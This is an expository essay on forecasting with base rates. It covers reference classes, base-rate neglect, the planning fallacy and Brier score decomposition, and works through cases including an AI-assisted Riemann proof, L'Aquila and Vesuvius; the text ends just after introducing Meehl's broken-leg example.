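# When a correct base rate misleads about the one case that matters

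## Base rates, reference classes and calibration

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases, such as the share of patients who survive an operation or the share of building projects that finish late. Forecasters use it to predict a new case by treating it as one more member of the class. Since the 1970s psychologists have gathered considerable evidence that people give base rates too little weight, and much advice on forecasting now starts with them. But a rate that is correct for the class can still be a poor guide to an unusual member, and in some fields a few unusual members account for most of the money, the deaths or the discoveries.

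When the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the base rate and the details of the case had pointed in opposite directions. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the interesting zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread lie on a single line. The base rate comes from a small dataset from the research group AI Impacts. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal recorded when conjectures referenced on Wikipedia were posed and settled, and found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, however old it is. Bergal lists reasons to distrust the figure (people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and very hard problems may become more notable), but none of them obviously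 makes the yearly chance large.

By the autumn the details looked different. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) reported that in August Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On October 6, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. One concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version that confines the zeros to a band around the line. On November 19 someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls answering that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. The next day the Anthropic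 mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several separate checkers.

Few forecasters had come close. Häggström notes that the median estimate on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, stood at 2035 days before, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. If the yearly chance is constant, a median nine years away implies about 7% a year, so the Metaculus users had already moved to more than ten times the rate of the reference class. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that some of those predictions were probably stale. Mowshowitz also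 reproduces a forecast by Claude, which gave 0.05% for 40 days. Bergal's curve gives 0.06% for 40 days, so Claude's forecast was roughly the unadjusted base rate.

One surprise cannot show that any of these numbers was wrong, because events with a probability of 0.05% happen about once in two thousand tries. It is harder to say how much the October news should have changed the estimate of someone who started at 0.6% a year.

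### The inside view and the outside view

A *reference class* is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. Bergal's reference class is notable conjectures. Someone else might have chosen famous problems that AI companies were attacking in 2026, and choosing between such classes is itself difficult. Predicting a case from the record of its reference class is called *reference class forecasting*, or taking the *outside view*. Predicting it from its own details and causes is called taking the *inside view*. Aaronson's answer at dinner was an inside view. It rested on a causal account of why this case should turn out differently from its class, which we can call a *case-specific mechanism*. Humans had produced nearly all of the record, but they were no longer the only ones working on the problem.

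*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) did much to popularize the two views. It argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics. Its best-known illustration comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked Seymour Fox, a team member and expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had started from nothing and reached the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had eventually given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated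 the present team slightly below average. Kahneman and Lovallo took this to imply an even chance of failure, and seven to ten years of work if the team succeeded. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished some eight years later.

Kahneman's later account, *Beware the 'inside view'*, adds that Fox's own estimate, made minutes earlier, was well within the optimistic range. Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. Kahneman does not treat the outcome as proof of the method, since he thinks the accuracy of the outside forecast was "surely a fluke". He argues for the method on general grounds, because a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside forecast is nowhere near it. That seems right, and the same restraint applies in the other direction to the Riemann proof.

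EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records that "outside view" has also come to mean deferring to other reasoners' views or looking at a person from a third-person standpoint, and that some writers would rather drop the phrase. The arguments for reference class forecasting do not necessarily support these other practices.

### Base-rate neglect and Bayes' rule

The experimental case for base rates began with Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather mechanical young man with little feeling for other people, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and a third estimated what share of all graduate students each field enrolled. The likelihood rankings matched the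 resemblance rankings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97) and correlated negatively with the estimated shares (−0.65). More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, though the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch supposedly came from projective personality tests, and the psychology students guessed that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

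What should they have done? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

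An event with a low base rate can remain unlikely even after strong evidence for it. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, which is strong by everyday standards. The evidence raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, so the probability rises about ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 100/1,099, or about 9%. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100,000 cases, the event happens in 100 and does not happen in 99,900. If the evidence appears in 90% of the first group and 0.9% of the second, there are 90 true alarms and about 900 false ones, so roughly one alarm in eleven is true.

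For the Riemann hypothesis, the same calculation can be run backwards to find how strong the evidence needed to be. Someone who started from a 0.6% chance of a proof in the coming year would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 170 to reach an even chance. The October results were that strong only if such results were about 170 times as probable in a year that would bring a proof as in a year that would not. Nobody could look up that ratio, because no earlier year resembled 2026.

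Kahneman and Tversky designed a later experiment in the same paper that didn't require knowing the likelihood ratio. They told one group that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. The prior odds that a man is an engineer are 3/7 in the first group and 7/3 in the second. Each sketch multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, so the final odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)/(3/7), about 5.4. If the first group's answer is 50%, the second group's should be 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

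One of the five sketches was deliberately uninformative. It described a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and well liked. Both groups gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer. Yet when they were given no description at all, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. So people knew how to use a base rate, but a few lines of irrelevant detail were enough to make them ignore it. This is *base-rate neglect*. How general it is remains open to argument. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, revisited the engineers and lawyers problem and asked whether the neglect depends on how people represent the problem, particularly on whether they believe the sketches were drawn at random. That objection concerns how people reason and doesn't change the arithmetic.

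### The planning fallacy and the advice to start from the class

The other main body of evidence comes from people's predictions about their own work. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the "planning fallacy", the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier schedules. Their explanation is partly arithmetical. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is improbable, but with ten independent ones at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 65%. A planner who thinks through the steps sees ten unlikely problems, while the time similar buildings took includes delays from all their mishaps, even those nobody would have thought to list.

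Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met that date. In a later experiment in the series, the bias disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect their past experience with their prediction. Without that instruction, participants had relevant information but did not use it, as had happened with Seymour Fox.

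Kahneman and Tversky's remedy in the 1977 report has five steps: choose a reference class, work out the distribution of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how well such estimates predict outcomes in this field, and pull the estimate toward the class average accordingly. In symbols, with r between 0 (intuition has no predictive value) and 1 (perfect prediction),

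prediction = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Suppose novels of some type sell 10,000 copies on average, and an editor who loves a manuscript feels it will sell 50,000. If the correlation r between the editor's estimates and actual sales is 0.3, the prediction should be 22,000. An editor whose impressions have never had anything to do with sales should predict 10,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had yet evaluated this procedure systematically and that attention to the class does not guarantee accuracy. They added that for some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, there is hardly any relevant record and the expert must rely on the details alone.

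In 2005 the American Planning Association nevertheless encouraged its members to use reference class forecasting in addition to traditional methods, in a statement that *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, gave general readers much the same advice in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, telling them to start with the class and then adjust for the case. Kahneman likewise calls the base rate an anchor for further adjustments. The standard advice has therefore always been to go beyond the base rate, although people often invoke it as if it meant stopping there.

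### Scoring a forecaster

Given enough forecasts, one can measure whether adjusting helps. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

A good score depends on both calibration and resolution. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, among the events to which they give a probability p, a fraction p happen. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they said 30%. *Resolution* is how far the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. A forecaster can have good resolution but poor calibration. The thesis students are a loose parallel, since they gave dates rather than probabilities. Their estimates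 were three weeks too early on average but correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so they were good at telling the slow theses from the quick ones despite their strong bias.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into parts that correspond to these virtues. Sort N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group k contains n_k forecasts of probability f_k, and the event happens in a fraction o_k of them. Over all N cases the event happens in a fraction o. Then

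Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o),

or, in words, score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. The first term measures the gap between what the forecaster stated and what happened. (The name is unfortunate, since a *high* reliability term means *poor* calibration.) The second measures how far the groups differ from the overall frequency, and it comes off the score because such differences are useful. The third depends only on how common the event is, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. In practice analysts often have to round the forecasts to form the groups, and estimates of the separate terms are biased, as *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* warns.

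Now take a forecaster who states the base rate every time. There is only one group, so f_1 = o and o_1 = o. The reliability term is (o − o)² = 0, which is perfect calibration. The resolution term is also (o − o)² = 0, so the forecasts do not distinguish any case from any other. What remains is o(1 − o), the uncertainty term. (This supposes that the stated rate is the frequency in the very cases being scored. A rate from the past earns the same result only if the frequency has not changed.)

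The numbers look odd when an event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases turn out to be the kind that matters, and a forecaster with some real knowledge picks out 50 cases that include 8 of those 10.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0% for every case | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 16% for 50 cases, 0.21% for the other 950 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 0.0087 |

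An investor or a health ministry would pay a great deal for the third set of forecasts and nothing for the second, yet their Brier scores differ by only 0.0013. The score counts every case equally, and 990 of these cases are easy. Even if one of the ten events matters more than the other 999 cases together, predicting it will barely change the score.

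## Four situations in which a correct base rate seems to mislead

Suppose a volcano erupts about once every 1,000 years. The people living on its slopes find this reassuring and stay, and it erupts this year. The survivors will probably say the base rate misled them. They could mean at least four different things, and each needs a separate check.

- Bad luck. A 0.1% chance was the best estimate anyone could have made, and the unlikely thing happened. One eruption can't confirm or refute this. The check is to gather many forecasts of about 0.1% made in the same way and see whether the event followed about once in 1,000 times.
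- Ignored evidence. The rate was right for an ordinary year, but the lava had changed color and nobody adjusted the forecast. The check is whether somebody knew this before the eruption, and how often the lava had changed color with no eruption following.
- A wrong decision. The chance really was 0.1%, but an eruption would kill everyone and leaving was cheap. The check keeps the probability fixed and asks whether it already justified leaving.
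- A wrong class. Something under the mountain had changed, so its history was no longer a guide, or the figure came from volcanoes of another type. In that case similar forecasts should keep failing in the same direction, which bad luck gives no reason to expect.

A single disaster can fit more than one of these descriptions, and people who argue about it afterwards often have different ones in mind.

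### Rules that are right 99.9% of the time

The volcano comes from *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about people whose job is to notice rare events. A guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. They are always the wind, so eventually he stops checking. A doctor finds that her patients nearly always get better, so she stops examining them and tells everyone to take two aspirin. Over her career she misses two or three cases of cancer or something equally serious. Each rule is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander complains that a rock with the rule written on it would do the job just as well. The guard and the doctor give the same answer in every case, so in scoring terms their judgments have no resolution.

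On Alexander's island the volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen appoints scholars to watch it. Some try to read the signs and occasionally tell her that the lava looks odd. The others secretly belong to a cult that consults a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes confident scholars, so after 500 years only cultists are left, and then the volcano erupts. The chance of 500 quiet years is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so on most such islands the cultists would have a perfect record for the whole period.

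Alexander suggests several reasons why real experts might drift toward always giving the same answer as the rock. They may be lazy, or they may fear the embarrassment of being wrong when the rock is right. False alarms are also much more common than missed disasters, so over any ordinary period the people who never raise an alarm look more accurate.

The essay also claims that such experts create false confidence. Suppose you start out 99.9% sure that some threat is not real. Several experts tell you they have looked into it and it is nothing, so you move to 99.999%. Your odds have gone from 999:1 to 99,999:1, so you treated their agreement as having a likelihood ratio of about 100. But if they all used the rule you started from, they would have told you the same thing whether or not the threat was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and you should have stayed at 99.9%. Your new estimate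 of the chance that the threat is real is 100 times too low.

Some readers objected that this only restates "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for consequential events that past experience gave no reason to expect. Alexander replied that black swans are good examples, but that his point was that over-updating predictably follows when experts copy a rule. The objection is partly right about the volcano, since one event does nearly all the damage. But the islanders know that the volcano will erupt some day and know the rate, so an eruption isn't much of a surprise in Taleb's sense. Double counting can also happen where no single mistake does much harm. Another of Alexander's characters hires whoever went to the best college, and a second interviewer with the same habit adds no information about the candidate.

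### When a small probability justifies acting

How much does it matter that a forecaster has no resolution? Take 1,000 cases, 5 of which turn out to be disasters. Forecaster A gives the base rate, 0.5%, every time. Forecaster B gives 20% to 20 cases, which include 4 of the disasters, and about 0.1% to the other 980, which include the fifth. Both have essentially perfect calibration. Their Brier scores are

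A: (5 × 0.995² + 995 × 0.005²) / 1,000 = 0.0050

B: (4 × 0.8² + 16 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.999² + 979 × 0.001²) / 1,000 = 0.0042

A rock that gives 0% every time scores 5/1,000, which is also 0.0050. As in the earlier example, the three scores are close together.

Decisions can separate them much further. Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents the harm, and a disaster without the precaution costs L. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it pays L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average if C < pL, which gives the rule

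act if p > C/L.

If the precaution costs 1 and a disaster costs 100, the threshold is 1%. Someone who relies on A never reaches it and loses 5 × 100 = 500. Someone who relies on B takes the precaution in 20 cases, which costs 20, and loses 100 on the disaster B missed, for a total of 120. With other stakes the comparison changes:

| Cost of a disaster | Threshold C/L | Loss with the rock (0%) | Loss with A (0.5%) | Loss with B (20% or 0.1%) |
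|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 500 | 500 | 120 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 520 |

When a disaster costs only 4, B's knowledge is worthless, because even a 20% chance doesn't justify the precaution. When it costs 500, someone with only the base rate should take the precaution every time, and will then suffer no disasters. The rock's owner never takes it, so the base rate and the rock lead to different decisions even though their Brier scores are nearly the same. Part of the trouble in Alexander's stories comes from rounding a small probability down to zero.

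The table also helps to tell a wrong decision from ignored evidence. With a disaster cost of 100, the person who trusts A loses 500 but decides correctly given what A said, because 1,000 precautions would have cost 1,000. That person lacked B's information. With a disaster cost of 500, someone who hears "0.5%" and does nothing decides wrongly, and could have avoided the mistake without a better forecast.

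An average score can rank the wrong forecaster first when rare events matter most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines a test in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half concern rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the other half gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% questions gets about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. A sensible precaution is to test a scoring scheme on invented forecasters before using it on real ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) uses six invented forecasters, including "NeverWarnNate", to test a scheme for a hazard-warning service.

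Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied the cost/loss rule to a real volcano, Vesuvius. They wrote the threshold as

C/L = R / (V × E),

where R is the economic loss per person from an evacuation, V is what the authorities are willing to pay to save one life, and E is the share of the evacuated population who would owe their lives to the evacuation if the volcano erupted. For a three-month evacuation they put R at about 8,000 euros. They inferred V from a program that offered families 30,000 euros to move out of the danger zone. That is about 8,600 euros a person to remove a risk of death of roughly 1%, or 860,000 euros per life, which they rounded down to 800,000. With E at 10%, the threshold is 8,000 / (800,000 × 0.1) = 10%.

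By this calculation, officials should evacuate the area around Vesuvius even when there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen. Marzocchi and Woo warn that many of their inputs may need substantial revision, and the threshold is quite sensitive to them. If E were 20%, for example, it would be 5%. Still, even a 10% threshold is far below the confidence that scientists usually want. In simulated eruptions near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists tended to wait until the probability was reasonably high before calling for evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo think this may be the best strategy for volcanologists, who don't want to be blamed for a false alarm, but it is a poor one for the people living on the volcano.

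### Mowshowitz's defense of the rock

Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander in *Rock is Strong*, and much of his reply concerns the drawbacks of greater caution that the stories leave out. The pillow shop probably hired its guard to deter thieves and satisfy the insurance company, and a guard can do both while working on a crossword. The doctor, at two patients an hour for 40 years, sees 160,000 people. If she misses three fatal cancers and one was untreatable, that is one avoidable death per 80,000 visits. Mowshowitz weighs those deaths against the tests and needless treatments that her patients avoided.

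Under the cost/loss rule, with Marzocchi and Woo's value of 800,000 euros per life, a 1 in 80,000 chance of preventing a death justifies spending up to 10 euros a visit. Most scans cost more than that, even before counting the harmless tumors they find. Pressing on the patient's stomach for a minute costs less, and if that would have caught the cancers, the doctor should have done it. So Mowshowitz seems to be right about the tests and Alexander about the examination.

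The same reasoning applies to another of Alexander's characters, a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes. Mowshowitz suggests that his rivals' warnings may have been so unreliable that a warning meant only a 2% chance of a hurricane. A shipowner should then cancel a voyage only if losing the ship would cost more than 50 times as much as cancelling. If people cancel when the loss would be smaller than that, the warnings do more harm than good. Mowshowitz adds that the calculation is very different for a disaster that could kill everyone, as an engineered plague or an unsafe artificial general intelligence might.

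Mowshowitz also doubts that real rules of this kind are right 99.9% of the time. A futurist who says that nothing ever changes will sometimes be wrong, and Mowshowitz predicts that his Brier score will then "explode". This isn't quite right, because a miss adds at most 1 to the total before averaging, which is why the rock in the example above did so well. The prediction does hold for the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and so is infinite when an event given 0% occurs. The logarithmic score also favors B more, putting B's average penalty 43% below A's, compared with 16% for the Brier score.

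In the island example, Mowshowitz blames the queen. She asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them, so the scholars learned to tell her what she rewarded. She could have rewarded warnings that were reasonable at the time, become suspicious when years passed without any, and kept several teams that didn't talk to each other. She could also have had someone dump strange-smelling material near the crater to see who reported it. This last idea seems especially good because it measures how often the watchers notice a sign without waiting centuries for an eruption.

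Mowshowitz thinks the listener is mostly to blame for false confidence. If you know that a rule is right 99.9% of the time, you should expect experts to know it too, so their agreement should hardly change your view. If an expert brings up the threat unprompted to dismiss it, that may even be a reason to worry slightly more. If the rule is right only 90% of the time, Mowshowitz would update on the experts' agreement, because it at least confirms that the listener has put the case in the right class. This doesn't refute Alexander's arithmetic, but it means the damage depends on whether listeners can tell how the experts reached their view, and often they can't.

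### Bad luck or ignored evidence at L'Aquila

Early on April 6, 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. A swarm of small earthquakes had been shaking the area for about three months. In hindsight the swarm looks like ignored evidence, but how strong was that evidence?

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, reconstructed the daily probability of an earthquake of at least that size. It was 0.002% based on the long-run record alone, and about 0.01% after including the swarm's higher rate of small shocks. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, estimated a larger increase, perhaps as much as 100-fold, which would still leave the probability well below 1% a day. Jordan, who chaired an international commission on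 the disaster, estimated that the chance of a false alarm if one was issued was more than 100 times the chance of a missed earthquake if none was.

On one account, the L'Aquila earthquake was mostly bad luck, because a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably not have justified evacuating the city. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) ran a cost-benefit analysis for L'Aquila in *When are mitigation actions warranted* and concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. They recommended focusing on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

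Gulia and colleagues then added another piece of evidence. In most places the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or more follows the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where a measures how active the area is and b how quickly large earthquakes become rarer than small ones. Around L'Aquila b was normally 1.0, so each step up in magnitude made earthquakes 10 times rarer. In the last week of the swarm it fell to 0.66, which makes them only about 4.6 times rarer per step. From magnitude 1.3, the smallest in the analysis, to 6.3 is five steps, so the change multiplies the expected number of large earthquakes by 10^(5 × 0.34), or about 50. The daily probability rises to about 0.45%, which is enough to pass the threshold for a short-term evacuation.

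The authorities do not seem to have ignored this, because nobody had an established method for turning a falling b into a forecast in April 2009. Gulia and colleagues say that one can compare the different periods of the sequence this way only in retrospect. They partly checked for false alarms by comparing the drop with fluctuations in b elsewhere in Italy over the same years, and it stood out at three standard deviations. This is less impressive than it would be for a place picked at random, because they picked L'Aquila for its earthquake, and a country with many seismic areas will produce some large fluctuations by chance. Even a correct forecast of 0.45% would have been followed by no large earthquake more than 99% of the time.

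The real failure at L'Aquila was a false reassurance. An amateur had been predicting earthquakes from radon measurements, and officials wanted to calm the public. Just before a meeting of the government's risk commission on March 31, an official of the civil protection department told reporters that scientists saw "no danger", because the small shocks were releasing energy. The commission itself correctly concluded only that small shocks are not a sure predictor of a large one. The official's statement was false, because the probability of a large earthquake, though small, was growing, and the swarm had raised it.

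This mattered because some precautions are much easier than evacuating a city. Jordan recounts that after a strong shock on the night of April 5, Vincenzo Vittorini debated with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to sleep outside, as people in the region often do during a swarm. Vittorini remembered the reassurances and persuaded them to stay in. The building collapsed and killed his wife and daughter.

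Whether staying in was a wrong decision, given the probabilities at the time, depended partly on how hard a night outside would be. Suppose the building had a 1 in 10 chance (an invented figure) of killing each person inside if a large earthquake came. With a 0.01% chance of an earthquake and Marzocchi and Woo's value for a life, a night outside was worth 0.0001 × 0.1 × 800,000 = 8 euros a person. With a 0.45% chance, it was worth 360 euros. Even on the lower estimate, a family that didn't much mind a night outdoors had reason to go, while a family with a sick child might reasonably have stayed. People could make that choice sensibly only if somebody told them that the risk was small but higher than usual.

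### When the class no longer fits

Heat records provide enough cases to check what happens to a base rate when the underlying process changes. Suppose a weather station has 43 years of July temperatures. If the climate is stable and the years are independent, next July is as likely as any of the previous 43 to have the hottest reading, so the chance of a new record is 1/44, or about 2.3%. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. A forecaster who still says 2.3% will underestimate the chance at many stations year after year, which bad luck can't plausibly explain. A forecaster who only counts past temperatures will do even worse, giving a new record a probability of zero because no temperature in the data is above the old one.

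Other cases never belonged to the class that the base rate describes. Alexander describes a skeptic who debunks telepathy and Bigfoot and then, by the same rule, dismisses every drug proposed for COVID-19. Alexander counts her dismissal of the antidepressant fluvoxamine as a mistake. *Rock is Strong* points out that one mistake is compatible with 99.9% accuracy only if she has written 1,000 columns, which takes about ten years at two a week. The rule is practically perfect for perpetual-motion machines because physics rules them out, but an existing drug might help against a new virus, and her success rate on claims like Bigfoot is very little evidence about whether it does. Scoring her verdicts on drugs separately from the rest would reveal the error.

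The housing crash of 2008 is harder to classify. Many bankers behaved as though American house prices could not fall across the whole country. Prices had not done so for decades, but they had fallen in Japan and Britain in the 1990s, so a reference class that included other countries would have shown that it was possible. Mowshowitz, more cynically, suggests that the bankers were relying on a bailout if prices fell. If so, they may not have been mistaken about house prices. Their decision was sensible for them but terrible for everyone else, and a better base rate would not have changed it.

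### Judging forecasts after the event

All of these cases came to attention because something extreme happened, so they are a biased sample for judging forecasts. Suppose a Forecaster C joins the 1,000-case example and gives a 90% chance of disaster every time. On the five disasters alone, C looks best, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with about 0.71 for B and 0.99 for A. Over all 1,000 cases, C's score is about 0.81, by far the worst. Anyone who followed C's advice would have spent 1,000 on precautions, twice what the rock's owner lost if each disaster cost 100.

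Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named and analyzed this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and an honest forecaster will look bad. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know (variance 1/3) and a part nobody can know (variance 2/3). The "perfect" forecaster states the knowable part. The "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast. A third forecaster always states the overall average, zero. The table gives the three forecasters' mean squared errors.

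| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Overall average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist wins on the highest outcomes because those outcomes are high partly by chance. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages 2/3, so the perfect forecast is on average about 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is about 1.17 too high. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster wins on the extremes too when the knowable part is large enough, but economies and earthquakes are probably not that predictable.

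They found the same reversal in forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters did worse than a simple baseline when they scored only the quarters with unusually low growth or high inflation. When scored on the high-inflation quarters alone, all four models even seemed, implausibly, better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

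*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler illustration. A supermarket forecasts average sales for each item. Every item has some chance of selling, so a correct forecast is above zero, and any item that sold nothing today had a forecast above its actual sales. A manager who looks only at those items will conclude that the forecaster is biased, however good the forecasts are. The manager can avoid this mistake by checking calibration, for example whether all the items with a forecast of 10 sold about 10 on average.

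This point was central to a recent dispute about weather forecasting. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, an earlier study found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. That study concluded that such models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. But the models forecast roughly the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of the average will tend to underestimate cases chosen because they broke records. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes, using all eligible cases over land in 2022 so that false alarms counted as well as misses. The AI systems beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, though their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records.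 Part of their advantage on heat arose because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records.

People who correctly call one extreme event may be worse forecasters than average. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derived this from a formal model and found support for it in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. In the survey, economists who did better on the extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. This is because a forecaster who weighs all the information seldom makes an extreme prediction, while one who overreacts makes many, and some of them come true. Fang worries that we may give forecasting awards to "a procession of cranks" (NYU Stern, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*).

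Scoring all cases does not fully solve the problem when the events are very rare. Lerch and colleagues also tested scores designed to give extra weight to extremes. If no extreme event occurs in the sample, these scores favor whoever gave such events the lowest probability. The queen's cultists would have had the best scores for 500 years. So the public tends to reward the rock in quiet times and the alarmist after a disaster, and we can't tell from a short record whether either has any forecasting skill.

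*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to exaggerate, after learning an outcome, how well one could have foreseen it. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% when told to judge as if they didn't know it. The bias doesn't always take the same form. Participants in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as *less* foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Anyone who wants to know what a forecaster believed should therefore look for a dated record. Outcome bias is the related error of judging the quality of a decision by its result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*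 replicated a 1988 experiment on it and found larger effects than the original, even among people who agreed that the outcome should not count.

In 2012 judges in the L'Aquila case convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. The amateur with the radon detectors had become famous for his predictions. Jordan found that at least two of them were false alarms, and found no hard evidence that he had given anyone a valid prediction of the main earthquake. The falling b value has a much better scientific basis, but it too is an explanation offered after the event. To test it, seismologists would have to fix the rule in advance, apply it to every swarm, and count the swarms that fade away along with the few that don't. Jordan's commission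 recommended such continuous testing for all earthquake forecasts.

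## When facts about a case should override the base rate

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the best-known example of a fact that should override a statistical prediction. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists now use *broken-leg fact* to mean a rare fact about a case that plainly overrides a statistical prediction.

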